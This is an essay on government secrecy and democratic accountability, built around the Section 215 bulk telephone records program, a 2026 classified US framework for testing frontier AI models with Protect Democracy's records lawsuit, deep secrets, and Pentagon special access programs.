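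Suppose a government secretly leases a harbour to a foreign navy for forty years and can cancel the lease only at the five-year mark. If the files open in year four, voters can elect a government that will cancel it, but if they open in year 25, voters can only learn how the decision was made and wait fifteen years for the lease to end. The timing of the review should therefore depend on the last date on which the decision can be reversed, whereas most declassification deadlines depend on the age of the document.

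Late review still has some value when officials repeat a policy. The citizens who read the informers' files after ten years cannot undo the spying on the trade union, but they can stop the police from doing it again. The assassination of Prime Minister X would happen only once and could not be undone. A review could lead to prosecutions, compensation for his family or a stricter law, and an official who expected these might have refused to take part, but citizens would still have had no say in whether their country killed him.

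Some decisions also weaken the people who are supposed to review them. If a secret operation helps a governing party rig the next election, the scheduled review may come only after voters have lost any fair way to remove the party.

A favourable verdict at Time Three does not remove the problem either, because Mokrosinska's point about vindicating emergency measures still applies. Citizens who like the harbour lease may forgive the ministers who signed it, but if no rule allowed the ministers to sign in secret, they still acted without authority.

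Later review may help governments. *Democracy, Transparency, and Secrecy in Crisis* cites Michael Colaresi's 2014 finding that states with retrospective oversight have higher military spending, more support for military action and more success in crises. Citizens may be more willing to trust officials they can check later. However, success in a crisis does not show that citizens approved the policy, and we can infer little from it about irreversible decisions.

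When a decision cannot be reversed, any check has to come before officials act. Citizens can still debate and approve the rules in advance, but someone independent must examine the particular decision beforehand and have the power to stop it. If the only safeguard is that historians will later read the files, anyone judging the program should not count that in its favour.

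## Checking whether the rules themselves are public

Officials can privately reinterpret, waive or add to a secrecy rule that parliament has passed, so that they end up applying a different rule from the one it voted for. Anyone judging a secret program therefore has to check whether citizens can read the rules that officials actually apply. If citizens can't, even a large majority in parliament shows only that people approved of different rules.

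### Publishing the rules without the secrets

Pozen argues that a government can make its secrets much shallower without revealing their contents. One of his proposals is to require more second-order disclosure, and he describes several ways of doing it.

The simplest step is to publish the rules for classifying information. Anyone can look up the American executive order on classification to see who may classify a document, which eight kinds of information qualify and how long the secrecy can last. The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal a crime or avoid embarrassment, and a critic who thinks they have done so can cite that rule.

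A published order is useful only if officials follow it. In December 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who had read classified Justice Department opinions on surveillance, told the Senate that, according to one of them, a president who departs from an executive order has "modified or waived" it rather than violated it, and need not tell the public. Citizens could then go on reading a rule that no longer applied. This is arguably worse than having no published rule, because they would have no reason to ask for the real one.

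A legislature can also require agencies to report the types of secret activity they carry out. A police force that started breaking into computers would then have to add that to its published list. But counts alone can be misleading. The Justice Department reported publicly that in 2012 it had made 212 applications for business records to a secret surveillance court. Some of those applications covered the calling records of millions of people, though a reader might have assumed they concerned 212 suspects.

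A duty to report legal interpretations would have been more informative. It would require officials to disclose how they read a statute when they decide it lets them do something most readers would not expect. Before 2013, American law already required the government to send the surveillance court's significant interpretations to a few committees of Congress, but did not require it to publish them.

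Sweden instead has a register of official documents that the public can normally read even when the documents themselves are secret. Each entry gives the date, a reference number, the sender or recipient and a brief description of the subject. Authorities may omit the correspondent or the subject if either would reveal the secret, so that the rest of the register can stay open. They must register secret documents, though they may leave ordinary ones unregistered if they keep their files in good order.

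A journalist who finds an entry in the register for May 3 with the subject left blank knows there is a document to ask for, so its existence is no longer a deep secret, but she may not know whether it is worth asking for. She also learns very little from the register about the rules officials follow, unless one of the listed documents contains them.

### Secret facts and secret law

Hiding a rule does different damage from hiding a fact. Donohue (2019), in *(Dys)Functional Secrecy*, considers secrecy separately in deliberation, information, law and the courts. She sees real advantages in secret deliberation, for much the same reasons as Kogelmann, but she is far more worried about secret law. She argues that it threatens the structure of the state, and that a legal system which hides its law from the public may not count as a legal system.

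Deliberation can become law without anyone changing the document. Suppose a government lawyer writes a memorandum suggesting that a statute might allow the police to open letters. This is advice, and she should be free to give it without embarrassment. If the police then start opening letters because of her memorandum, it becomes part of the law they work under. According to Donohue, the reasons for keeping the memorandum secret then change, because it now guides behaviour.

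In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller gives a well-known account of why law should be public. He imagines a king called Rex who drafts a code and announces that he will decide all disputes by it, but keeps its contents a state secret. To Rex's surprise, his subjects deeply resent this. They know that the code exists, that Rex wrote it, and that it will govern their cases, but they can't follow it or challenge it.

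Fuller thought laws were worth publishing even if only one person in a hundred looked them up, since others often copy people who know the law. Publication also lets people criticize the law and notice when officials ignore it. These last two reasons apply even to rules that only officials have to obey, so they partly answer Mokrosinska's point that many secret policies do not guide citizens at all.

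He did allow an exception for secret weapons research, which seems reasonable for rules addressed only to the people doing the work. A chemist in a weapons laboratory can read the safety code on the wall, and people outside can't break it by accident. The exception is harder to extend to rules that affect people outside the laboratory, such as rules about whose land the army may take or whom doctors may inject with plutonium.

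In *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015), the legal scholar Dakota Rudesill found secret law in all three branches of the American government. Congress makes some of it through classified annexes to its reports, which direct how agencies run and pay for secret programs. Rudesill considers living with secret law as it is and abolishing it, but prefers to regulate it by principles such as these:

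- Public law prevails wherever it conflicts with secret law.
- Secret law should not spread. He calls this the "Anti-Kudzu Principle", after a vine that smothers whatever it grows over.
- The government tells the public when it creates secret law, even if it withholds the text.
- Secret law expires, and the government publishes it, on set dates unless there is a good reason for delay.
- Several groups of people review it, including Congress and senior non-partisan lawyers in all three branches.

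The principle that public law prevails is the most important of these and probably the hardest to apply. Officials rarely admit that a secret rule conflicts with a public one, and usually describe the secret rule as an interpretation of the public one. The notification principle is easier to check, because the government either announced the rule's existence or did not.

### A public statute with a secret meaning

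Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, let the FBI ask a court to order people or organizations to hand over "any tangible things" for an investigation into terrorism or espionage. From 2006, the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe the things were relevant to an authorized investigation. Americans argued about Section 215 in public for years. Librarians were especially worried that agents would ask what people had been reading, and many people called the section the library provision.

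In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved a much broader use of Section 215. The court meets in secret and at the time heard almost only from the government. It ordered telephone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of all their customers' calls. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA had been collecting such records since October 2001 on the president's authority alone.

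The government's argument went roughly like this:

1. The NSA wants to find unknown people who are in contact with known terrorists.
2. It cannot tell in advance which calls will reveal those contacts, so it needs all the records in order to search them.
3. The whole collection is therefore "relevant" to terrorism investigations, although nearly every record in it concerns someone with no connection to terrorism.

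The argument is not absurd, but few people reading the word "relevant" in 2006 would have guessed that it could cover the phone records of most Americans. The court did not write an opinion explaining its interpretation until August 2013, more than seven years after it first approved the collection.

The court's orders required an analyst to start each search from a number that she had reasonable grounds to link to a terrorist group, and allowed her to follow its contacts outward for three steps. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, later calculated that, if each number had 75 new contacts, one search would reach 75 numbers at the first step, 5,625 at the second and more than 420,000 at the third.

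The NSA did not always follow these rules. In early 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the agency had been checking new records each day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the agency had broken the safeguards so often that this part of the system had "never functioned effectively", and for several months he required the NSA to get the court's approval for searches. The secret oversight therefore did some good, but the customers didn't know about the rules or the violations, and Congress renewed Section 215 the following year without a public debate about either.

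### Who knew how the government read Section 215

Before Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and again in 2011, the administration prepared classified papers for members to read in a secure room, describing the bulk collection. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass the paper on to the rest of the House, which had many newly elected members. Members who knew about the program could not tell their constituents what they were voting for.

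In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he could not tell them what the interpretation was. The *New York Times* sued for a report on the subject and lost in 2012. By then, anyone who followed the debate closely knew that there was a secret interpretation, so it was a shallow secret to them. The program itself was still a deep secret to most of the public.

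Public officials also gave misleading answers. In March 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at an open hearing whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". On June 5 the *Guardian* published a court order, leaked by Snowden, that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over its customers' calling records daily.

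In January 2014 the oversight board concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The majority gave four reasons based on the statute:

- The records had no link to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them.
- If the records of every call are relevant, the word "relevant" no longer limits anything.
- The statute did not let a court order companies to hand over records that they had not yet created.
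- The statute let the FBI collect records for its investigations, but did not mention the NSA.

The two dissenters thought the government's reading was reasonable. The board also reported that it could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. It recommended that the government publish the main points of its legal analysis when the public cannot tell from a statute's text how much power the government claims.

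In May 2015 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, also held that the program went beyond the statute, reversing the judge who had upheld it in December 2013. It did not decide whether the program was constitutional. The government had argued that Congress adopted the government's reading of Section 215 by renewing it. Courts often presume that legislators who re-enact a statute accept its established interpretation, but the Second Circuit refused to presume this because many legislators, and all of the public, had not known about the interpretation.

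This ruling gives some legal support to the idea that people cannot approve a rule they have not seen. But the court was interpreting a statute, and it left Congress free to authorize the same program openly.

### What the telephone program would have needed

To pass this test, the government would have had to publish its interpretation in 2006, or at the latest before the 2010 renewal. It could have said in one sentence that it believed Section 215 allowed it to collect telephone records in bulk, including those of people under no suspicion, and search them for terrorists' contacts. It could still have kept secret the companies' names, the phone numbers it searched and the results.

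Had the program been public, some terrorists might have stopped using telephones, as al-Qaeda allegedly did with its satellite phones. But anyone planning an attack already had reason to expect the NSA to be interested in his calls, and the program continued for more than two years after the *Guardian* revealed it. Ordinary customers had much less reason to expect the agency to be collecting their records. By Luban's standard, the customers' objections were also more justified than the terrorists' attempts to hide.

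It is less clear that the public would have rejected the program. Seven weeks after the first report in the *Guardian*, the House voted 217 to 205 against an amendment to end the bulk collection. Congress ended the collection in June 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act, which required the government to request records by a specific term, such as a telephone number, and left the rest with the phone companies. Legislators could have made either choice in 2006 if they had debated the program openly.

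The Act also requires the government to review each surveillance court decision that includes a "significant construction or interpretation" of the law, and to publish as much of the decision as practicable. If even an edited version would be too dangerous to publish, the Attorney General must ordinarily publish a summary of the interpretation. This is a fairly exact form of second-order publicity, because the government must ordinarily disclose how the court interpreted the law even when the facts of the case stay secret.

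The duty has two gaps. First, the court approved the collection in 2006 without a full explanation, and a government lawyer could argue that such an order contains no interpretation to publish. Second, the duty does not cover interpretations that the executive branch makes without taking them to the surveillance court. If officials had gone on collecting the records on the president's authority alone, this part of the Act would not have required them to disclose it.

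### The 2026 framework for testing AI models

Citizens could read Section 215 but did not know how the government interpreted it. By contrast, they know that the US framework for testing frontier AI models (the most capable AI systems) exists but cannot read it, which puts them in roughly the same position as King Rex's subjects.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to create the framework. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave them 60 days to complete two tasks. One was to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets the threshold, after consulting other officials.

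The other task was to design a voluntary framework for AI developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer could also help the government choose these partners, who would get the model early to protect critical infrastructure. The order did not designate this framework as classified, and it stated that nothing in this part authorized compulsory licensing.

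The classified measurements come fairly close to what Thompson proposed. The public knows that there is a secret test, what it broadly measures and who applies it. The government has a plausible reason for hiding the details. A developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which capabilities worried the NSA. Keeping the framework secret as well is harder to justify.

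Officials were controlling access to models before the framework was ready. On June 12 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, directed the AI developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center pointed out that the classified testing process could not have been in place by then. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and the order led to a worldwide suspension. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30. Around the same time, OpenAI limited its new models to partners vetted by the government.

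The public was also losing some of the information it had about testing. In a June 26 letter, Senator Budd asked two White House officials about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the federal government, had been directed to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but would not say what was in it. The official reportedly said that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day several technology companies went to Washington to review the text. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only a select group of companies would know the details.

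Some of the framework leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed on the meetings, it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". If this is right, outsiders could have given useful feedback on the framework. An AI researcher might have asked why a dangerous open model, which anyone can download, needs less testing than a closed one, or suggested a better definition.

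Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that a lack of accountability would be inconsistent with democratic values and would probably reduce public trust. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic matters that nobody had publicly settled, including which models the framework covers, who has access to its text and whether developers may share their models with foreign governments.

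### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarianism in the United States, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms on which they take part and the legal authority for the program. It did not ask for the classified measurements or the threshold. It sued four agencies on September 1.

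Protect Democracy's argument for disclosure is close to Fuller's. Congress cannot oversee a program whose terms it has not seen, courts cannot review an action they cannot identify, and a company that fails to become a trusted partner cannot find out why. The public cannot tell whether officials chose partners for good reasons or as a favour. Protect Democracy also argued that, because developers release new models every few weeks or months, officials would apply the hidden rules several times before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

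The case also involves GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House announced in July with a short press release. It appears to depend on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share cybersecurity information. Protect Democracy noted that Congress had to decide within weeks whether to extend those protections, even though the administration had not published the program's terms. The renewals of Section 215 in 2010 and 2011 had a similar defect, but in that case the public did not know that the program existed.

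The government first released records in September, 132 pages in all. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of the useful material blacked out. As expected, the pages did confirm that two senior White House technology officials took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records.

On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list that the government had to provide:

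| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, the 2015 cybersecurity law, and privileged communications |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 cybersecurity law, and confidential commercial information |

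The list included nothing described as terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government withheld key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

### Weighing the government's reasons

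The national security exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified. But in August a White House official reportedly described the framework as unclassified. The official may have been wrong or speaking loosely about a document with some classified parts, or the government may have classified the framework later. The published classification order allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. A judge could reasonably ask who classified the framework and when.

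Protect Democracy had asked for records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and the government answered with the draft executive order, which dated from May and contained discussions with Justice Department lawyers. If the draft only records lawyers trying out arguments, there is a good case for keeping it private. But if officials now rely on those arguments to run the program, the arguments have become working law on Donohue's account. The government could keep the discussion private and still publish a paragraph stating which statutes or constitutional powers it relies on.

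An earlier case in the same court suggests that a judge might doubt the claim of privilege. In 2013 Judge Ellen Huvelle ordered the Obama administration to release an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, which it had distributed widely within the government and then withheld as a presidential communication. She criticized governing by "secret law". Her decision does not bind other judges, and in the new case the government also relies on national security.

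The reasons for hiding the trusted partners' names are stronger. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists. Hackers would also like to know which organizations have an unreleased model, because stealing it from a poorly defended partner might be easier than stealing it from its developer. These are reasons to withhold the names, but not the criteria for choosing partners. A hospital, for example, can publish how it ranks patients on a transplant waiting list without naming them.

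Even if the government wins in court, the framework could still fail the test of second-order publicity. A judge in a records case decides whether an exemption lets the government withhold a document, not whether citizens know enough about the rules to have approved them.

### Does a voluntary framework count as law?

A defender of the administration could say that the framework is not secret law because it is not law. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop it if it tried. On this view, the framework resembles a confidential agreement between a government and its suppliers.

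Critics reply that companies have little real choice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and Conner also describes it as de facto licensing. They have a point. A restaurant owner would probably agree to a voluntary inspection if the health inspector had closed the restaurant next door last month with ninety minutes' notice. He might also hesitate to sue the inspector, so the possibility that a court would stop an unlawful scheme may not reassure him much.

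On the other hand, the June directive relied on export controls and came before the framework. Nothing public shows that the government would use those controls against a company for declining to take part. Whether the framework is binding depends mainly on what happens to companies that refuse. Outsiders cannot check this without the framework's text and some record of how officials have used it.

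Whether companies have a legal duty to accept the framework's terms may not matter very much for this test. Officials use the framework in the public's name to help decide who gets early access to powerful technology, so citizens have a claim to know the terms either way. The companies that attended the August meeting know the rules, so they are better off than Rex's subjects. But Pozen's point about variety also applies, because the outsiders who know the rules are mostly companies with a direct interest in them and good reasons not to annoy the government.

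### What the framework would have needed

The government could have met most of this test on August 3 by publishing the seven pages, with any details of the classified measurements blacked out. It would also have had to state its legal authority, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and the consequences, if any, of refusing to take part. These disclosures would probably not have defeated the framework's purpose. Knowing that the government may have a model for 30 days does not help a developer cheat on a test, and the order had already made that public.

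The government might fear that some companies would object to the terms once they saw how it treated their competitors. But a company excluded by unfair criteria would be right to object, so by Luban's standard such opposition would count against the secrecy. If the text contains details that would help someone steal a model, officials could remove them and explain in general terms why.

The government could wait to publish the partners' names until the developer has released the model to everyone, when there is much less reason to steal it from a partner. If a partner still had a good commercial reason to stay anonymous, the government could publish the number of partners in each industry and show the full list to a congressional committee. Waiting decades, as with ordinary classified files, would make disclosure almost useless to anyone who wanted to correct how partners are chosen for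 the next model.

Publication alone would not amount to approval, since the president created the framework by order and Congress has not voted on it. Congress could debate the published text and then authorize, amend or forbid it, as it eventually did with the bulk collection of telephone records.

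## Judging a secret whose existence is hidden

Protect Democracy could sue over the framework for testing AI models because the public knew it existed. If the White House had hidden the framework's existence, nobody would have requested the text, and there would have been no refusal for a judge to review.

In February 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, told reporters that some things are known unknowns and others are unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". He added that the unknown unknowns tend to be the difficult ones. Many people mocked him for this, but Pozen thinks he was right about government secrets. The case against deep secrets, which Pozen builds partly on the work of Gutmann and Thompson, has four steps:

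1. People cannot ask about, check or influence something they do not suspect.
2. Officials who hide a policy this completely cannot know that the public would agree to it.
3. Citizens cannot meaningfully consent in advance to acts they will have no way of learning about.
4. If officials hide a policy's existence because disclosure would defeat it, the policy fails Kant's publicity test.

### Nobody can ask

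Gutmann and Thompson write that citizens are "entirely at the mercy of the secret-keepers" when a secret is deep. The Bush administration's prisons for terrorism suspects are an example. The public soon knew that the military was holding men at Guantanamo Bay. Lawyers went to court for some of them within weeks, and in 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could hear their challenges. Meanwhile, the CIA was holding other men in secret prisons abroad, known as black sites. The *Washington Post* first reported on these prisons in November 2005, perhaps four years after the CIA had set them up. Before then, hardly anyone outside the government knew enough to bring a case.

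Most ways of forcing a government to disclose something begin with a request. The National Security Archive, a research group that relies heavily on the Freedom of Information Act, pointed out in its response to Pozen's article that people who use the Act have to describe the records they want. Courts act only when someone sues, and Congress cannot cut the budget of a program it has not heard of. Pozen therefore argues that the US Constitution, which depends on each branch knowing roughly what the others are doing, forbids informational "black holes" in government.

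Officials who keep a deep secret also lose access to what outsiders know. Suppose an army secretly plans to store nerve gas in a disused mine. A hydrologist at the nearest university knows that the mine floods every ten years or so, but she has no reason to mention it. If the army had announced only that it was looking for somewhere to store dangerous chemicals, she might have warned it about the flooding.

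People also misread events when they don't know what caused them. If the CIA killed Prime Minister X and nobody suspected it, his country might blame a rival party or a neighbouring state, and Americans would base their opinions about the region on the same mistake.

This first step is hard to dispute, but it applies fully only when a few like-minded officials keep the secret. Judges and legislators may be checking a program even if the public has never heard of it. Knowing that a secret exists also helps people only to the extent that they have the power to act on it, as the Soviet labour camps showed. Citizens therefore lose the most from deep secrecy where courts, elections and newspapers work well.

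Defenders of deep secrecy can't assume that deep secrets usually leak, because nobody knows how many never do. Some do eventually leak, but that may happen years too late. Pozen also expects leaks of deep secrets to cause more anger than leaks of shallow ones, since people who had no warning are more likely to feel that the government has duped them.

### Would the public have agreed?

Officials who run police informers have some evidence that the public accepts the practice, because voters know about it and keep electing governments that allow it. An official keeping a deep secret has no such evidence. Pozen points out that the official could not test her belief that the public would agree without making the secret much shallower.

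This is slightly overstated, since she could look at how people reacted to similar policies. A CIA officer considering a new assassination plot in 1976 had excellent evidence, because a Senate committee had just described the old plots and President Ford had responded by banning political assassination. But this evidence is useful only when the new policy resembles one that people have already judged. Officials in 1945 could have learned very little from it about how people would judge plutonium injections.

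She could also ask her colleagues, but how much their answers help depends on how independently they judge. Suppose five officials each have a 70 percent chance of judging the public's view correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. If they share information and assumptions so completely that they are always right or wrong together, the majority will be right only 70 percent of the time, the same as a single official.

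The Bush administration's counterterrorism policy was often closer to the second case. Pozen describes a self-appointed "War Council" of five that became the president's main source of advice on many matters. For nearly two years, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who knew about the president's domestic surveillance program. The department would not show its legal justification for the program even to the National Security Agency, which was running it.

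### Consent to the unknowable

Officials may be unable to find out what citizens think of a deep secret, and Pozen doubts that citizens could solve this problem by authorizing such secrets in advance. Citizens who approve the rules for police informers delegate a power whose outline they understand. But he thinks that authorizing a small group to do things nobody else can learn about, check or influence means giving up self-government on those matters. He compares this to a vote to give up the right to vote, or a contract to give away an inalienable right. He also doubts that a statute authorizing deep secrecy could set limits clear enough for it to count as law.

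People sometimes authorize things they cannot foresee. A man going into hospital may give his daughter a general power of attorney, which lets her sell his house or move his savings without asking him. He can revoke it and demand an account of what she did. But he could do neither if he did not know she had acted, and by the time he found out, she might already have sold the house.

The comparison with giving up the vote also fits some arrangements better than others. Citizens who abolish elections lose the means of bringing them back, but they give up much less, and only until a known date, if they allow hidden weapons research for five years under a fixed budget, with publication afterwards.

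However, citizens also learn something about the secret from each of these limits. They would know that the government was probably developing a weapon, roughly what it cost and when they would hear about it. Each limit makes the secret shallower, and enough of them would make it an ordinary shallow secret. Citizens can therefore consent to a program that officials hide from them, but only to the extent that they know what sort of program it might be. Pozen's objection is strongest against a blank authorization, such as a law that lets the president do anything he considers necessary and tell nobody.

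### The Kantian step

A deep secret is often useful to officials because even a vague announcement would defeat it. Pozen points out that this is both the main practical reason for keeping such secrets and the reason they fail Kant's test. He concludes that officials cannot publicly defend a deep secret, because if they could make a case for it to the people it affects, it would not need to be deep.

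A government can argue in public that it must sometimes develop weapons without admitting that they exist. It cannot argue publicly for a particular hidden weapon without revealing it, but the same is true of a planned police raid. Still, a general maxim may conceal the point at issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a follower of Sidgwick could submit the maxim that "any means should be deemed appropriate if they serve the utilitarian ideal". This might well pass the publicity test, because it does not mention secrecy. A defence ministry could likewise submit "we do what national security requires".

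Luban's question about who would defeat the policy is more useful here. Hiding a program's existence keeps it from citizens and legislators as well as from enemies, so we should ask which of them the officials fear. Failing Kant's test counts for little if the fear is that a foreign army would move its missiles on hearing of the program, but it counts heavily against the program if the fear is that Congress would cancel it, because Congress is entitled to do so. Officials often have both fears, as Vannevar Bush did about the atomic bomb.

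### When a program's existence reveals its content

The best reason for hiding a program's existence is that some programs have only one possible purpose. If the American government had announced in 1940 that it had a secret program involving Japan's diplomatic code, Japan could have inferred the purpose without further details. The government could have kept a shallow secret only by disclosing something much more general, such as that it tried to read foreign messages.

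Intelligence officers also worry that an adversary could uncover a secret by combining facts that look harmless. A federal appeals court accepted this argument, known as the mosaic theory, in 1978. A building permit, an unusual order for cooling equipment and three job advertisements for Korean speakers may each mean nothing alone, but someone who already knows that a secret program exists will look for such clues and try to fit them together. Pozen accepts that this gives officials a coherent reason to hide even a program's outline. He objects that the theory has no natural limit, since almost any fact might be the one an adversary needs, and that the secrecy it justifies also stops citizens and allies from combining facts in ways that could improve the policy.

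The mosaic argument is about what enemies might learn, so it is a better reason for keeping information from the public than from Congress. Telling ten legislators about a codebreaking program in a closed room does not in itself inform Japan, though they might leak it. Some officials have claimed that Congress leaks heavily. Pozen calls this claim plausible but knows of no evidence that the Bush administration or its defenders offered for it.

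Other common reasons for secrecy, such as frank discussion and personal privacy, do not require this much depth.

### Secrets that last a few weeks

Pozen also imagines that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) finds a new virus in one part of the country. The agency does not yet know how dangerous the virus is or how it spreads. A warning might cause panic and stigmatize infected people, so officials say nothing for a while. If the virus turns out to be harmless, their silence may look like the right decision.

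A short deep secret has an advantage over a long one because the public can judge the officials who kept it while they are still in office and the evidence is fresh. If the CDC published its reasons after two weeks, Congress could change the rules before the next outbreak.

But two weeks of secrecy may do permanent harm. A woman with weak lungs might have stayed at home if she had heard about the virus, and she cannot take that precaution afterwards. Pozen objects that the CDC is expert in viruses but has no special skill in weighing the risk of panic against people's freedom to protect themselves. By telling neither the White House nor Congress, it would make that decision alone.

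Police searches show how officials can keep a brief secret without deciding everything themselves. The police do not warn a suspect that they are coming, but they normally need a warrant, so they have to tell a judge what they are looking for and why. Pozen reads the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which governs searches, as making the secret shallower before officials act on it. A similar rule could require the CDC to convince an official from outside the agency before withholding a warning.

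### Necessity

Keeping a program completely hidden might sometimes be the only way to prevent a disaster. Pozen calls this the best liberal democratic argument for deep secrecy, "if one can call it that". Officials would damage democracy in one place so that it could survive everywhere else. He replies that this is an argument about consequences, which treats deep secrecy as a possibly lesser evil but does not show that citizens authorized it. He concludes that deep secrets have no democratic justification in ideal theory.

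This doesn't prove that such a secret is wrong. A hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard has no permission from its owner, but few people would say she acted wrongly. Pozen accepts that if a deep secret could reasonably be expected to save the nation, the president may have a constitutional licence, and even a duty, to keep it. But he warns that this argument is dangerous because it lets presidents decide when to use a tool that increases their own power.

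The argument also assumes that the people keeping the secret are pursuing the right goal and will make better decisions without outside help. Defenders often don't ask whether a shallower secret would have worked. They tend to compare the hidden program with no program, when they should compare it with the same program after a briefing for Congress.

Poland's case shows that a government can use one threat to justify keeping a secret about something else. In her essay for the Blog of the APA, Mokrosinska describes how Polish leaders relied on their alliance with the United States for protection against Russia, and so thought that security required them to help with the CIA's secret detention program. The government then refused to confirm or deny that there were black sites in Poland. A threat from Russia had become a reason to hide a prison for terrorism suspects. In 2014, more than ten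 years after the CIA had moved two of the prisoners elsewhere, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland had violated their rights.

Mokrosinska draws on the philosopher David Owen in holding that such measures can at most be vindicated later. Owen contrasts vindication with justification, which requires reasons that officials could have given beforehand. An official who claims a justification can also claim the right to do the same again, whereas one who hopes for vindication has to admit that she broke a rule and let others judge her. Mokrosinska mentions two forms this judgment might take, a decision by prosecutors not to bring charges or a public judgment that excuses or endorses what officials did, but she does not choose between them.

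Abraham Lincoln did something like this openly in 1861, when he let the army hold people without trial in parts of the country and defended the decision to Congress that July. In 1863 Congress passed a law authorizing such detentions. Nobody can vindicate an act they never hear about, so officials who intend to keep a secret forever cannot use this defence.

### American programs that officials may deny

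The United States has made hidden programs a routine part of its defense bureaucracy. A special access program restricts information more tightly than its classification level normally requires. Officials acknowledge that some of these programs exist, but they may deny the existence of others, which are called unacknowledged programs.

An unacknowledged program is not always a deep secret. The Air Force began flying the F-117 stealth fighter in 1981 and did not admit it existed until November 1988. By then a toy company had been selling a model of the rumoured aircraft for two years, with the wrong name and shape.

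In December 1987, while the F-117 was still unacknowledged, Congress passed a law regulating the Defense Department's special access programs. The law, section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, requires the department to report on these programs to the "defense committees", meaning the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both houses and the two Appropriations subcommittees on defense. The secretary of defense can waive the requirement to include particular information in most of these reports if he decides that including it would harm national security. He must decide this case by case and give the information, with his reasons, to the chairman and the ranking minority member (the senior member from the other party) of each committee. Pozen and others call programs handled this way "waived".

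| What the department must report | Ordinary program | Waived program |
|---|---|---|
| Each year, a brief description, milestones and costs | Defense committees | Chairmen and ranking minority members, for whatever the secretary leaves out |
| The reasons for making a new program a special access program | Defense committees | The same few members, for whatever he leaves out |
| A plan to change a program's classification or make information public, normally 14 days ahead | Defense committees | The same few members, for whatever he leaves out |
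| The existence of a new program, 30 days before it starts | Defense committees | Defense committees |
| Any change in the criteria for special access programs | Defense committees | Defense committees |

For a waived program, therefore, at most twelve of the 535 members of Congress must receive the withheld information, or fewer if one person holds two of the posts.

The secretary cannot waive the 30-day notice. But the statute does not specify what the notice must contain, so it might reveal little more than that a program exists. The committees also do not have to approve the program before it starts. If they object, they have 30 days to persuade the department or prepare to cut off the money. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* lets the official in charge of special access programs concerning nuclear weapons waive even the notice and the waiting period, provided that he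 informs the chairmen and ranking minority members.

Even the full annual report may contain more information about a program's cost than its purpose. It must include the cost in each past year and estimates for several future ones, but only a "brief description" of what the program does. Congressman Engel's experience suggests that a breakdown of costs reveals little about a program.

A note printed under section 119 also records that a later law set the annual reports to end on December 31, 2021. That law did not list the duty to give notice before starting a program among the requirements to end. A citizen who read only the main text would not learn about the end date, and she would have to search later laws to find out whether Congress had changed it.

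### Does approving the category approve the programs in it?

Citizens can read section 119, so they can know that special access programs exist without knowing which ones. A defender of the system could say that this is all Thompson asked for, since Congress passed the rule openly and has amended it several times, and anyone who dislikes it can campaign for its repeal. The defender could compare these programs to police informers, whom Parliament does not vote on individually.

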